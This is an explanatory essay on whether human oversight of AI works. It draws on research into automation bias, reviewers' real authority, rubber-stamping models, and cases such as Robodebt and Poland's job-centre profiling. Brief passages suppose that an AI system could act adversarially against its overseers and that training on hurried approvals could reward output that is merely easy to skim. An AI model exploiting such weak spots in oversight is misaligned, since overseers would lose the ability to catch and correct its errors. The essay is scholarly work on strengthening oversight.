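# Can human oversight of AI work under adversarial pressure or without real authority to intervene?

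## What is human oversight of AI, and when is it meaningful?

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people whose job is to notice problems and to prevent or correct harm. Examples include a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a brain scan and an official who signs off a computer-generated decision to stop someone's benefits. Legislators rely heavily on such oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that US policy bars agencies from using AI to remove the human from presidential decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

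Most definitions of human oversight share a core, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe as supervision by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight has to be deliberate. Somebody must assign the role, train the person who fills it and give that person a place in the organisation. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and this separates meaningful oversight from a formal step that changes nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives "meaningful" and "effective" slightly different senses, while Sterz and colleagues treat them as synonyms, but the difference matters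 little.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the system's output takes effect only once that person approves it, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself unless that person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. The two positions differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Baum and Laux point to an older scale of automation levels on which the step from level 5 to level 6 looks like any other. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so an absent overseer blocks every action. At level 6 the computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts if no veto comes.

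The vocabulary has mixed origins, which may be why people use it loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation (a person who prevents unintended harm), autonomous weapons (a person who authorises the use of force) and machine learning (a person whose feedback helps to train the model). The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list being in the loop and being on the loop as ways of achieving oversight. Baum and Laux count only the person on the loop as an overseer, because a person whose click the process needs in order to run is part of that process. Their usage is a minority one, and many rules do rely on the approver to catch mistakes, but they are right that a compulsory click does not show that the person checked anything.

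Approving every step also becomes impractical as systems do more on their own. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is inherently impossible for an AI agent that plans and acts across a long task. A person who monitors the agent instead needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Baum and Laux describe another option, in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them as they see how it behaves. For example, people can adjust the distance at which a car's emergency braking triggers, even though they can't veto the braking in the moment.

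Overseers also differ in how much of the system they can see and change. A *reviewer* checks individual outputs, while a board, a safety committee or a regulator governs the system as a whole. In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues use as an example, a radiologist overrides the software's finding for one patient, while a governance committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients and a clinical lead can suspend it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, considers platforms that match applicants to jobs. A reviewer may spot an absurd match, but somebody has to look at many matches together to detect the risk of long-term discrimination. A governing body learns late of harm to an individual, but it can decide against using the system at all, which reviewers can almost never do. The Commission's guidelines call oversight at this level "human-in-command".

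### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. In their account, a person can reliably avert a harm only if four conditions hold: causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (the person knows about the danger and the action), self-control (the person can carry out the action) and fitting intentions (the person wants to). Other researchers have adopted the list, including experts from several disciplines at a 2025 seminar that Langer and colleagues report on.

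An invented case helps to tell the four apart. A benefits office runs software that compares what claimants declare with their tax records and flags likely fraud. It flags a cleaner who declared everything correctly, because his employer reported three months of wages in a single month. A caseworker must review the flag before the office stops his payments and demands money from him. Her instructions allow her to reject the flag.

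**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the caseworker reads the file carefully, sees the employer's mistake and clicks "reject", but the payment software acts on the flag itself and her rejection goes into a log that nobody opens. Sterz and colleagues call this a *pseudo-option*, a choice that only seems to influence the system. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace in which the human's actions are "by default not considered". By Baum and Laux's test, the caseworker is only nominally in the loop, because the payments stop whatever she does.

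An option can be unattractive without being a pseudo-option. A button that halts an entire production line is expensive to press, but it works. Not every overseer needs a stop button. Sterz and colleagues think someone who supervises a university admissions tool may need only the ability to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. Committees can also lack causal power. The EDPS recounts that when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

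**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide. Even with a working button, the caseworker lacks this access if her screen shows only a name and a risk score of 87, and she cannot open the database that holds the wage records. She is alert and well-meaning and could save the man's payments in a second, but she has no way of knowing that she should. An overseer may be unsure of a good deal, provided she understands enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. Data alone may not supply that understanding. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers in the Basque Country who received scores from a tool for predicting severe partner violence often lacked the training to interpret them.

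**Self-control**, in this scheme, means that a person can decide on any of the available courses of action and then follow through. The caseworker may have the wage records and a working button but still miss the line that matters if the cleaner's file comes at the end of a ten-hour shift, after two hundred others. Sterz and colleagues mention severe lack of sleep, seizures, and work so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Speed alone doesn't rule out self-control, since they count an operator who presses the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot hits a colleague, as self-controlled. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's advice or lack of alerts instead of checking for oneself, can erode self-control as well as knowledge and intentions.

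In the classic real case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show. The driver's failure could be described as one of intention or of attention, but US accident investigators also faulted the company, whose design did too little to ensure that the driver watched the road.

An overseer has **fitting intentions** for the role when she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone involved. Suppose our caseworker is now rested and has the full file. She notices the employer's mistake but confirms the flag anyway, because her bonus depends on the number of frauds she confirms each week. Malice is also an unfitting intention. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overwrites high rankings for people of colour. Conflicts of role are probably more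 common. For example, a personnel manager's duty to correct unfair rankings can conflict with her duty to invite only the strongest candidates.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, closely resembled the invented case. It compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Many employees approved the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a problem of intentions because the staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the system. Employers can encourage good intentions by designing satisfying jobs, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends, but this may not stop someone whose interests conflict with proper oversight.

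Fear is hard to place in this scheme. The caseworker may want to reject the flag, have a working button, know what to do and be wide awake, but be deterred because her manager holds every rejection against her. Sterz and colleagues touch on this when they discuss accountability, noting that an overseer who has to justify each override in a report may let a wrong output stand. The EDPS restates self-control as "agency" and says operators can exercise it only if they do not fear consequences from their employer. On either reading, the office is at fault, and a replacement caseworker would face the same pressure.

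### Responsibility, and some arithmetic

Sterz and colleagues summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On the definition they adopt, people are morally responsible for an outcome exactly when they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. These are also the first three conditions for effective oversight, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also means well.

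If that is right, the caseworker with the dead button bears no moral responsibility for the cleaner's lost income, and an employer who points to her signature is blaming the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues describe the same trap, in which people receive the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to prevent it. The bonus-chasing caseworker is the reverse case, since she is fully responsible and no use as a safeguard. (Sterz and colleagues warn against reading legal liability into any of this.)

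The account relies heavily on vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting." The vagueness is intentional, since a factory robot and an admissions tool require different things of an overseer, but it leaves open how much effectiveness is enough. The four conditions also describe what a person is able and willing to do, whereas Gaube and colleagues look at the harm that results, and an overseer can meet the conditions without reducing harm. A caseworker who meets all four to a reasonable degree will still clear some real frauds by mistake, and judging whether her reviews do any good would require weighing those errors against the wrongful stoppages she prevents. A practical advantage of the conditions is that an office can check for them before anybody is harmed.

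Because all four must hold at once, modest weaknesses compound. Purely as an illustration, suppose that each condition holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If each of the four conditions is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, the caseworker could catch about 656 of 1,000 wrongful flags. Independence is a convenient assumption but surely false, since exhaustion, for example, damages knowledge, self-control and intentions together. If the failures all fell in the same cases, the figure would rise to 90%, and if they never coincided it would drop to 60%. A single weak condition matters more than how much the failures overlap. If the reject button works only a fifth of the time and the other conditions stay at 90%, the result is about 15%. Perfect knowledge, self-control and intentions would raise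 that only to 20%.

### Two ways for oversight to fail

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior who knows too little does best to rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposal, approving it without independent judgement. For an overseer of AI, real authority requires the right to decide as well as knowledge, time, working means of intervention and freedom from reprisal. The caseworker has formal authority in every version of the story, but she has no real authority when the button doesn't work or the screen is empty.

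The question of whether oversight can work has two parts. One is whether a person can protect anyone with only a formal right to overrule a system and no real authority to use it. A heavy caseload or a badly designed screen is enough to make this oversight fail, even if nobody intends it to.

The other part of the question concerns oversight under adversarial conditions, where some party gains if the overseer fails and acts to make that happen. In the benefits office, this could be a fraud ring, a supplier hiding its software's error rate or a manager who needs the savings. With more capable AI, it could be the system itself. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can themselves become targets. An opponent also makes the 66% average less informative, because that figure describes cases that arrive without regard to the overseer's weak spots. A fraud ring that knows which records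 the caseworker cannot open will build its false claims around those records, and her success rate on other files will not protect against it.

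## Can people catch an AI system's errors when they are free to overrule it?

In most laboratory experiments on AI oversight, participants can overrule the AI without penalty and usually have enough time to think. The results therefore give a baseline for how well people oversee an AI system when they have the authority to intervene. Under these conditions, people catch many errors but also miss many, often while feeling confident in their judgment.

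### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a caseworker confirms a false fraud flag. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the caseworker never opens the file of a fraudster the software missed. Aviation researchers described the bias before doctors did, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions cut even very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from 82.3% to 45.5%.

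People also make the opposite mistake and overrule advice that was right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, another 2026 review, reports that doctors frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. In a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to an AI model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who disliked AI missed fewer of its errors when checking tables of emissions data and were more accurate overall, but they also changed more entries that had been right.

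Whether a reviewer improves on the AI depends on both mistakes. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *s* the share of those that the reviewer leaves right, and *c* the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. Accuracy after review is

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *c*,

which beats the AI alone only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is larger than *a* × (1 − *s*). In words, the reviewer has to repair more than she breaks.

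An experiment at Google DeepMind supplies real numbers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid online raters to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. On 280 sentences about which the researchers' fact-checking AI was unsure, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Some raters saw the web evidence that the AI had collected but not its verdict. They were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly and on 64.0% of those that it got wrong:

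0.605 × 0.793 + 0.395 × 0.640 ≈ 0.733.

Handing these sentences to people therefore raised accuracy from about 60% to 73%. If the same raters could overrule an AI that was right 95% of the time, and their rates stayed the same, accuracy would drop to about 79%. The break-even point is an AI that is right about 76% of the time. The raters' rates would change in practice, because sentences that are easy for the AI are often easier for people too. Preventing one disaster may also be worth many small mistakes. Still, the calculation shows why a right to overrule everything can lower accuracy. Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3% against 87.7% for the AI alone, by accepting the AI's answer where it was confident and leaving the rest to a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence.

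### Physicians and a failing AI

The randomised study "Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics" (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) examined whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. The figures here come from Neely's summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help, and the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues.

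The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and eighteen (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so a score of 58% means that the physicians rejected its answer more often than not. Yet most of them did not report that the tool had broken. In a hospital, a doctor who overruled the tool without reporting it would save some of her own patients, but the faulty system would stay in use for everyone else's. According to Neely, the researchers recommend that organisations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions, which no single reviewer can see.

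One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is a popular remedy for automation bias because it is supposed to stop people from anchoring on the AI's suggestion. It did not improve performance. In the last block, the group that used it scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

Neely gives no reason for this. Clinging to first impressions doesn't explain it, because that should have helped the physicians in a block where the AI was always wrong. Perhaps the mismatched cues also misled their first judgement, so that committing to it early would offer no protection. With 48 people divided between two groups, some of the gap may also be chance.

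Neely lists other limits. The task involved a single diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. If anything, the abruptness makes the result more worrying, since a slow decline should be harder to notice.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. All could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. Those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Every participant had taken the course, so the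 trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

### Wrong code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where checking goes wrong. In the study, 36 programmers used an AI agent to write code for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks missed. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and change anything.

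They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In one task, for instance, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance ought to be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

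| Stage reached | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code.)

Almost all participants checked something, so laziness is a poor explanation for the missed defects. The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. Some participants reran an example they already had, or asked the agent that had written the code to check it. In five attempts, the participant misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen.

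Confidence was a poor sign of whether participants had caught a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Skill also mattered, with self-described beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

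A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The overall success rate of 39% doesn't generalise either, because the rate for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%.

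Together, these experiments show that the authority to overrule an AI system is not enough for meaningful oversight. Every participant could have rejected the faulty output, but those who didn't usually failed to recognize that it was faulty. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, had drawn a similarly pessimistic conclusion from earlier research.

### What helps, and how much

Better information sometimes helps people judge when to object to an AI's answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a bare answer, a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications, or a single answer with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step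 format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI, while the other two made no significant difference.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot its mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the answer. Those who saw a ranked list did much worse, following a wrong top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases.

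GPT-4 also gave better answers when it had to reason step by step, so the radiologists who saw that format received better advice. The format's advantage remained in a regression that adjusted for the correctness of the advice, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists.

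In the DeepMind experiments, showing raters only the evidence helped most, making them more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided raters on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. As the pool of raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

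Other results are also mixed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations helped people recover from AI errors on law-school admission test questions, but on a set of visual puzzles they raised confidence without raising accuracy any further. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen on which people check a web-browsing agent's work. The new screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each with links to the relevant step. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed (77%, compared with 73% on the old screen). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new screen (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The researchers suspect that a column of green check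 marks, some of them mistaken, was partly responsible.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* involved 72 physicians with AI training and six cases, with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Because the signal depends on other AI models, the method works only as long as those models don't miss the same errors ChatGPT does.

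Financial incentives can reduce people's over-reliance on AI, but not reliably. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with a financial stake in the answer were more likely to override AI advice and were more often correct. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, dynamic rewards for independent decisions reduced over-reliance, but fixed rewards led people to chase the payment at the expense of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of many ways to improve people's reliance on AI, also finds mixed results.

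A little extra work can matter as much as bonuses. When the people checking emissions tables in *Bias in the Loop* had to supply the right value for every entry they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and let more errors stand. This gives some support to Sterz and colleagues' worry about making overseers justify each override.

Quick feedback may be the most practical help on this list. Halfway through their session, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three solutions had fared, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised more of the defects afterwards, though they did not check more often. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the tasks or from suspecting a trap. Most workplaces can't give feedback like this, because nobody learns which recent approvals were wrong.

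### The irony of automation

A single session can't show how overseeing a system for years affects people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument on this subject in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about chemical plants and cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

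Taking over from an automatic process requires skill, and skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching the process may have become a beginner again, and must take over when something has already gone wrong and unusual actions are needed. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

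Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When the computer has the job because it decides better than a person, the operator also has no good standard by which to judge its decisions, and Bainbridge calls the monitoring task impossible.

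Her last irony is that the best automated systems may need the most expensive operator training, because they rarely need a human and so give their operators the least practice. She also worried that the first generation of monitors relied on skills learned in manual work, which their successors would never have.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend the argument to AI agents. They claim that supervising agents erodes the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision needs. It is a position paper with no new experiment. It cites research linking sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and fading professional skills, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. It also cites software developers who describe reviewing an agent's work as stultifying and who feel distant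 from the code, and it points to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Their conclusion is an inference from this evidence. Using AI to write an essay is different from supervising it, and a bored developer hasn't necessarily lost any skill. A direct test would follow overseers of AI agents for months and measure whether they catch fewer planted errors at the end than at the start.

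The experiments above offer only hints, and those are mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who said they often used AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects than less frequent users, which supports neither the idea of erosion nor the hope that users will adapt with experience. The DeepMind raters got better over time, but they were doing the fact-checking themselves. That fits Bainbridge's account, in which the damage comes from no longer doing the work. The erosion that Mitchell and colleagues fear is plausible for people who only approve the AI's work, but less so for those who still do part of the job themselves.

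The paper's most speculative claim is that training may make models harder to scrutinise. Developers use human approval as a sign that a model has done well, so if tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may reinforce those qualities. The paper calls this feedback loop "potential" and does not show that it has happened.

Their remedies include breaks, rotation and regular work without AI, similar to Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in every shift. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Neely would require this test of any executive who counts human review as a safeguard. Bainbridge had warned against raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the machine. Planting an occasional error, which the office removes before it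 does any harm, seems a reasonable compromise.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) argue in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that research on oversight consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and no longer reflects what overseers do at work. The studies' results could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people catch errors on the job.

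Two features of these experiments probably made errors easier to catch than they would be at work. The AI was wrong often, in half the cases in both ChatGPT trials, and the participants knew they were being studied. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, and Bainbridge expected attention to fail under those conditions.

In other respects, laboratory studies underestimate how well people catch errors. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have received more care. At work, professionals also know their cases, can ask a colleague, and may learn over the years how a particular tool tends to behave. For example, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often overrode a risk score that a technical fault had distorted.

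These experiments also leave out pressure from an employer. No participant had a quota to meet, a manager who had paid for the software and wanted it to look good, or a need to defend an override afterwards. The experiments can show that people who are free to overrule an AI system still miss its errors, but not how often people who notice an error let it pass to stay out of trouble.

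## What happens when a reviewer may overrule the system but lacks the power to do so?

A reviewer who notices an error still has to get the decision changed, and that depends on software, managers and rules that she doesn't control. Real deployments suggest that this step often fails, even where the rules clearly give her final authority.

The EDPS lists several flawed assumptions behind human oversight, including the belief that operators have the authority to decide. Authority is often part of the job description, and the EDPS itself defines an operator as a trained person who "has enough authority to override the system's decisions". But it warns that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with complex or specialised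 data.

### The parts of real authority

Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office has the knowledge and time that are part of real authority. She has read the cleaner's file and knows the fraud flag is wrong. She still needs five more things to save his payments.

The reviewer needs the *right to override*, which national rules may grant but a local manager may forbid her to use. She also needs a *working means* of overriding, so that her rejection reaches the payment software. According to the EDPS, many systems prioritize automation over manual input, which makes it hard to act quickly. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots hesitated or struggled to override software that unexpectedly pushed the nose down. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

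A reviewer has *standing to be obeyed* when other people act on her decision. She may be able to correct one file with a button, but if she discovers that the software mishandles every irregular wage payment, somebody above her has to repair or suspend it. Ofqual's outside advisers and the Royal Statistical Society both lacked this standing during the British grading affair. When the society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

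*Protection from reprisal* means the reviewer can override the system without damaging her own position. Finally, she needs an *available alternative* once she stops the system. When the automation failed on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the alternative was to fly by hand, and the EDPS attributes the crash partly to training that had not prepared the pilots to do so. When the British government dropped Ofqual's algorithm, it could fall back on the grades teachers had predicted.

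*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists a "practical ability to refuse or stop an action" among its requirements for reviewers, alongside information, competence and time. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets similar requirements and adds the ability to request further checks and to escalate a recommendation. Escalation matters because few reviewers will ever have the authority to suspend a whole system. Neither paper measures how often reviewers have these powers, but an office could learn a good deal about its own reviewers by having one reject a flag and checking whether the payments stop anyway.

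### A model of rubber-stamping

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how a superior can lose control while keeping her rights. A superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would be very bad for the superior. By putting in effort, she learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*.

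If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she isn't, she might pick the disastrous one, so she does better to approve the subordinate's proposal, which will suit him best but will usually be tolerable for her. The subordinate then has real authority, even though she could have reversed his choice.

Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and *α* the fraction of that value that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected payoff is

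*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the cost of her effort.

This example applies Aghion and Tirole's model of people in firms and governments to an AI system in the subordinate's place. Unlike the subordinate in the model, the benefits software always proposes something, so *e* is 1. Suppose the caseworker forms an independent view in 20% of cases, so *E* is 0.2. Out of 1,000 cases, she decides 200 herself and confirms the software's proposal in the other 800. The system therefore has effective control of 80% of the decisions, though she signs all of them.

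How much harm this does depends on *α*. Score her own informed decisions at 100 points, and suppose that the software's decisions are worth 90 on average. Leaving her effort aside, the office gets

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 90 = 92.

Her review recovers 2 of the 10 points the software loses. If the software's decisions are worth only 50, her review raises the total to 60, recovering 10 of the 50 lost points. Both times she recovers a fifth, because she can improve only the cases she thinks about.

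The model also explains why a conscientious reviewer might investigate so few cases. Investigating a case gains her (1 − *α*) × *B*, so she gains less as the system gets better. Heavy workloads and urgent decisions also discourage her by making it harder to investigate. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they become involved only once it is finished. A reviewer who first sees a case after the software has processed it is in much the same position.

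Even the 20% may be too high. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI advice, argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a manager may think hard about the three options the system shows her without considering any others.

The analogy between software and a subordinate has limits, though. In the original model, the superior's loss of control has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects less interference works harder to find good projects. Checking software's work doesn't reduce its effort, so there is less reason to leave it alone.

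Rubber-stamping also depends on what happens if the superior refuses. Aghion and Tirole point out that her formal authority becomes useless only because she would rather have a mediocre project than none. Where doing nothing is safe, an uninformed reviewer can still protect people by refusing. The benefits office could keep paying claimants until somebody has investigated the flag, and the caseworker would then do no harm by withholding her approval in the 800 cases she hasn't studied. (The office would lose some money to real fraudsters in the meantime.)

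Aghion and Tirole also consider a case where the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior can stop him later, at some loss to herself. She does so only if the project is bad enough that she gains more than she loses by stopping it. An employee who overrides an AI system may face extra work or a reprimand while a stranger gets the benefit. If so, she will let some errors pass that someone counting everyone's interests would correct.

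### The Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres scored each unemployed person on 24 items, such as age, education and willingness to move house, and assigned them to one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help they could apply for. About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. They had no right of appeal, so the job-centre counsellor was their main protection.

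Counsellors could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018). Later research put the share below 4%. The counsellors evidently knew about the option, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once.

Counsellors had to justify in writing any decision to overrule the software, but could agree with it effortlessly. The ministry could see every change, and a message highlighted in green reminded counsellors that the system registered them. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, researcher Jędrzej Niklas reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

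According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited counsellors from overriding the system because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, even though national rules still allowed overrides.

An override might not have helped the client much anyway. Moving someone out of the third profile made them eligible for more programmes, but the job centres couldn't afford to offer places to everyone eligible. A counsellor might reasonably wonder whether it was worth writing a justification when the client could still end up without a place.

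Few staff seem to have accepted the results because they liked the system. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted changes to it. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it, and often worked around it instead.

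Counsellors could influence the result during the interview. Clients answered open questions, and the counsellor matched their answers to a list that the clients could not see. The list gave 22 obstacles to finding work, but homelessness was not among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a counsellor who chose "too much competition" for a homeless client if the main problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. So counsellors had more influence than the records suggest, but they used it where neither the client nor an auditor could check it, and sometimes to the client's disadvantage.

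Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) observes in *How Context Matters* that earlier research on excessive trust in automation concentrated on the limits of human thinking. Her study of the Polish system found that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology also shaped what frontline staff did. Training counsellors to resist automation bias would not have removed the green message or the manager's ban on overrides.

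### Employers' interests and staff targets

Few studies directly measure what employees lose by overriding an AI system. The closest large study comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the EDPS, Gaudeul and colleagues reported in 2025 on experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that feature, and some received none. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

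This finding is relevant to how people use their authority, but it doesn't show that anyone feared punishment. Some participants may have believed that serving the employer was their job. If so, protection from reprisal might not be enough, because a loyal employee with complete job security might still approve an unfair decision that suits the company.

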